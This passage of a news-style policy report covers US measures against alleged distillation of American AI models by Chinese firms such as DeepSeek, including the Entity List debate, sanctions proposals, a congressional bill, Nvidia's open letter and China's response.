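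ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the government planned to share information with US companies, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It has done more to share information and help companies coordinate than to hold foreign actors accountable. The State Department asked diplomats in a cable to raise concerns about distillation with other governments, and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar. On 5 June, the president directed agencies in a memorandum to work with companies to protect advanced AI from malicious distillation, and the advisory followed in September.

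Punishing distillation has proved harder. The main tool under discussion is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American goods and technology. Collins (2026) reports in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the administration considered adding DeepSeek because of its alleged contributions to China's military and intelligence services, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Zhou (2026) points out in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government still hadn't listed any Chinese company over distillation by mid-October.

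Listing DeepSeek might not cut off its access to American models. CNAS says the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat using a model through an API as an export that the list controls. CNAS therefore wants the president to declare a national emergency and use sanctions powers to bar Americans from providing AI services to designated companies. Under its proposal, the government would first block resellers' finances, then those of the Chinese developers if they kept distilling.

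A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April. It had not become law by late November, when OpenAI was still calling for legislation to sanction distillers.

The American AI industry is divided on how far the government should go. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorized access to data, Caixin reported. The letter favored specific legal and commercial remedies for unlawful extraction. Meta and Microsoft signed it, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Broad restrictions could hurt Nvidia, which sells chips to companies that train models, and Meta, which uses distillation to make some models that it releases openly.

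Such remedies may be hard to use. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that US companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. OpenAI could still sue for breach of contract if it could prove a breach.

The strongest measure so far is a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies now need a license to do large-scale computing on advanced American chips in data centers abroad. The rule applies whether or not a company has distilled anything. If a company has, the rule restricts the training it would need to build a better model from the answers it collected.

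### China's response

China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations in the spring and said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. China's commerce ministry dismissed the September advisory.

Chinese officials were more flexible in private. US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the collection could be intellectual property theft. According to a US official who knew about the talks, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting in cases of theft. It made no concrete commitments. This account comes only from the American side, and neither government responded to Reuters' questions.

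In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies published a policy on AI in manufacturing that encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in factories. Reuters found no instruction in Chinese government documents to distill American models. The policy makes it plausible that Chinese officials knew their companies were using distillation, but it doesn't show that they knew about fraudulent accounts or disguised requests.
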